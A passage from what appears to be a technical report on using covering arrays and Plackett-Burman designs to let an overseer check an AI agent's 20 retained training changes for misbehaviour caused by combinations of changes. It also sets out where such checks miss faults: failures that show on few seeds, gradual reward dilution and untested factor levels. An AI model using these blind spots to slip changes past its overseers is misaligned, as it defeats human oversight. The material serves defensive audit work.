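The number of runs saved grows quickly with the number of factors. Eight runs can cover every pair among 20 on-off changes. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at NIST based their case for this kind of testing on records of software failures. In the systems they examined, including medical devices, a web browser and a NASA database, one or two factors were enough to trigger most failures, and no failure needed more than six.

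Some designs from earlier in the report happen to have this property. The 48-run design for the agent's 20 kept changes, a Plackett-Burman design plus its mirror image, includes every combination of any three changes exactly six times. So an overseer who runs it to estimate main effects can also check the 48 models for misbehaviour that takes three changes to produce.

The assumption that a bad combination fails every time suits software better than training. If a combination of three changes fails on only one seed in five, six runs of it have a 74 per cent chance of showing the failure, while a strength-3 array that includes it once has a 20 per cent chance.

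The evidence about software may also not apply to faults that build up gradually. If there are ten new reward signals of weight 0.1 each, instead of three of weight 0.3, the main signal's share falls below 60 per cent only when at least seven are on. An array of strength 3 is not guaranteed to include a run with that many on, so the overseer should always add the delivered configuration.

A covering array also tests only the levels listed for each factor. Sengupta's next-token bug depended on a single factor, network width, but an array without the faulty width could never have triggered it.
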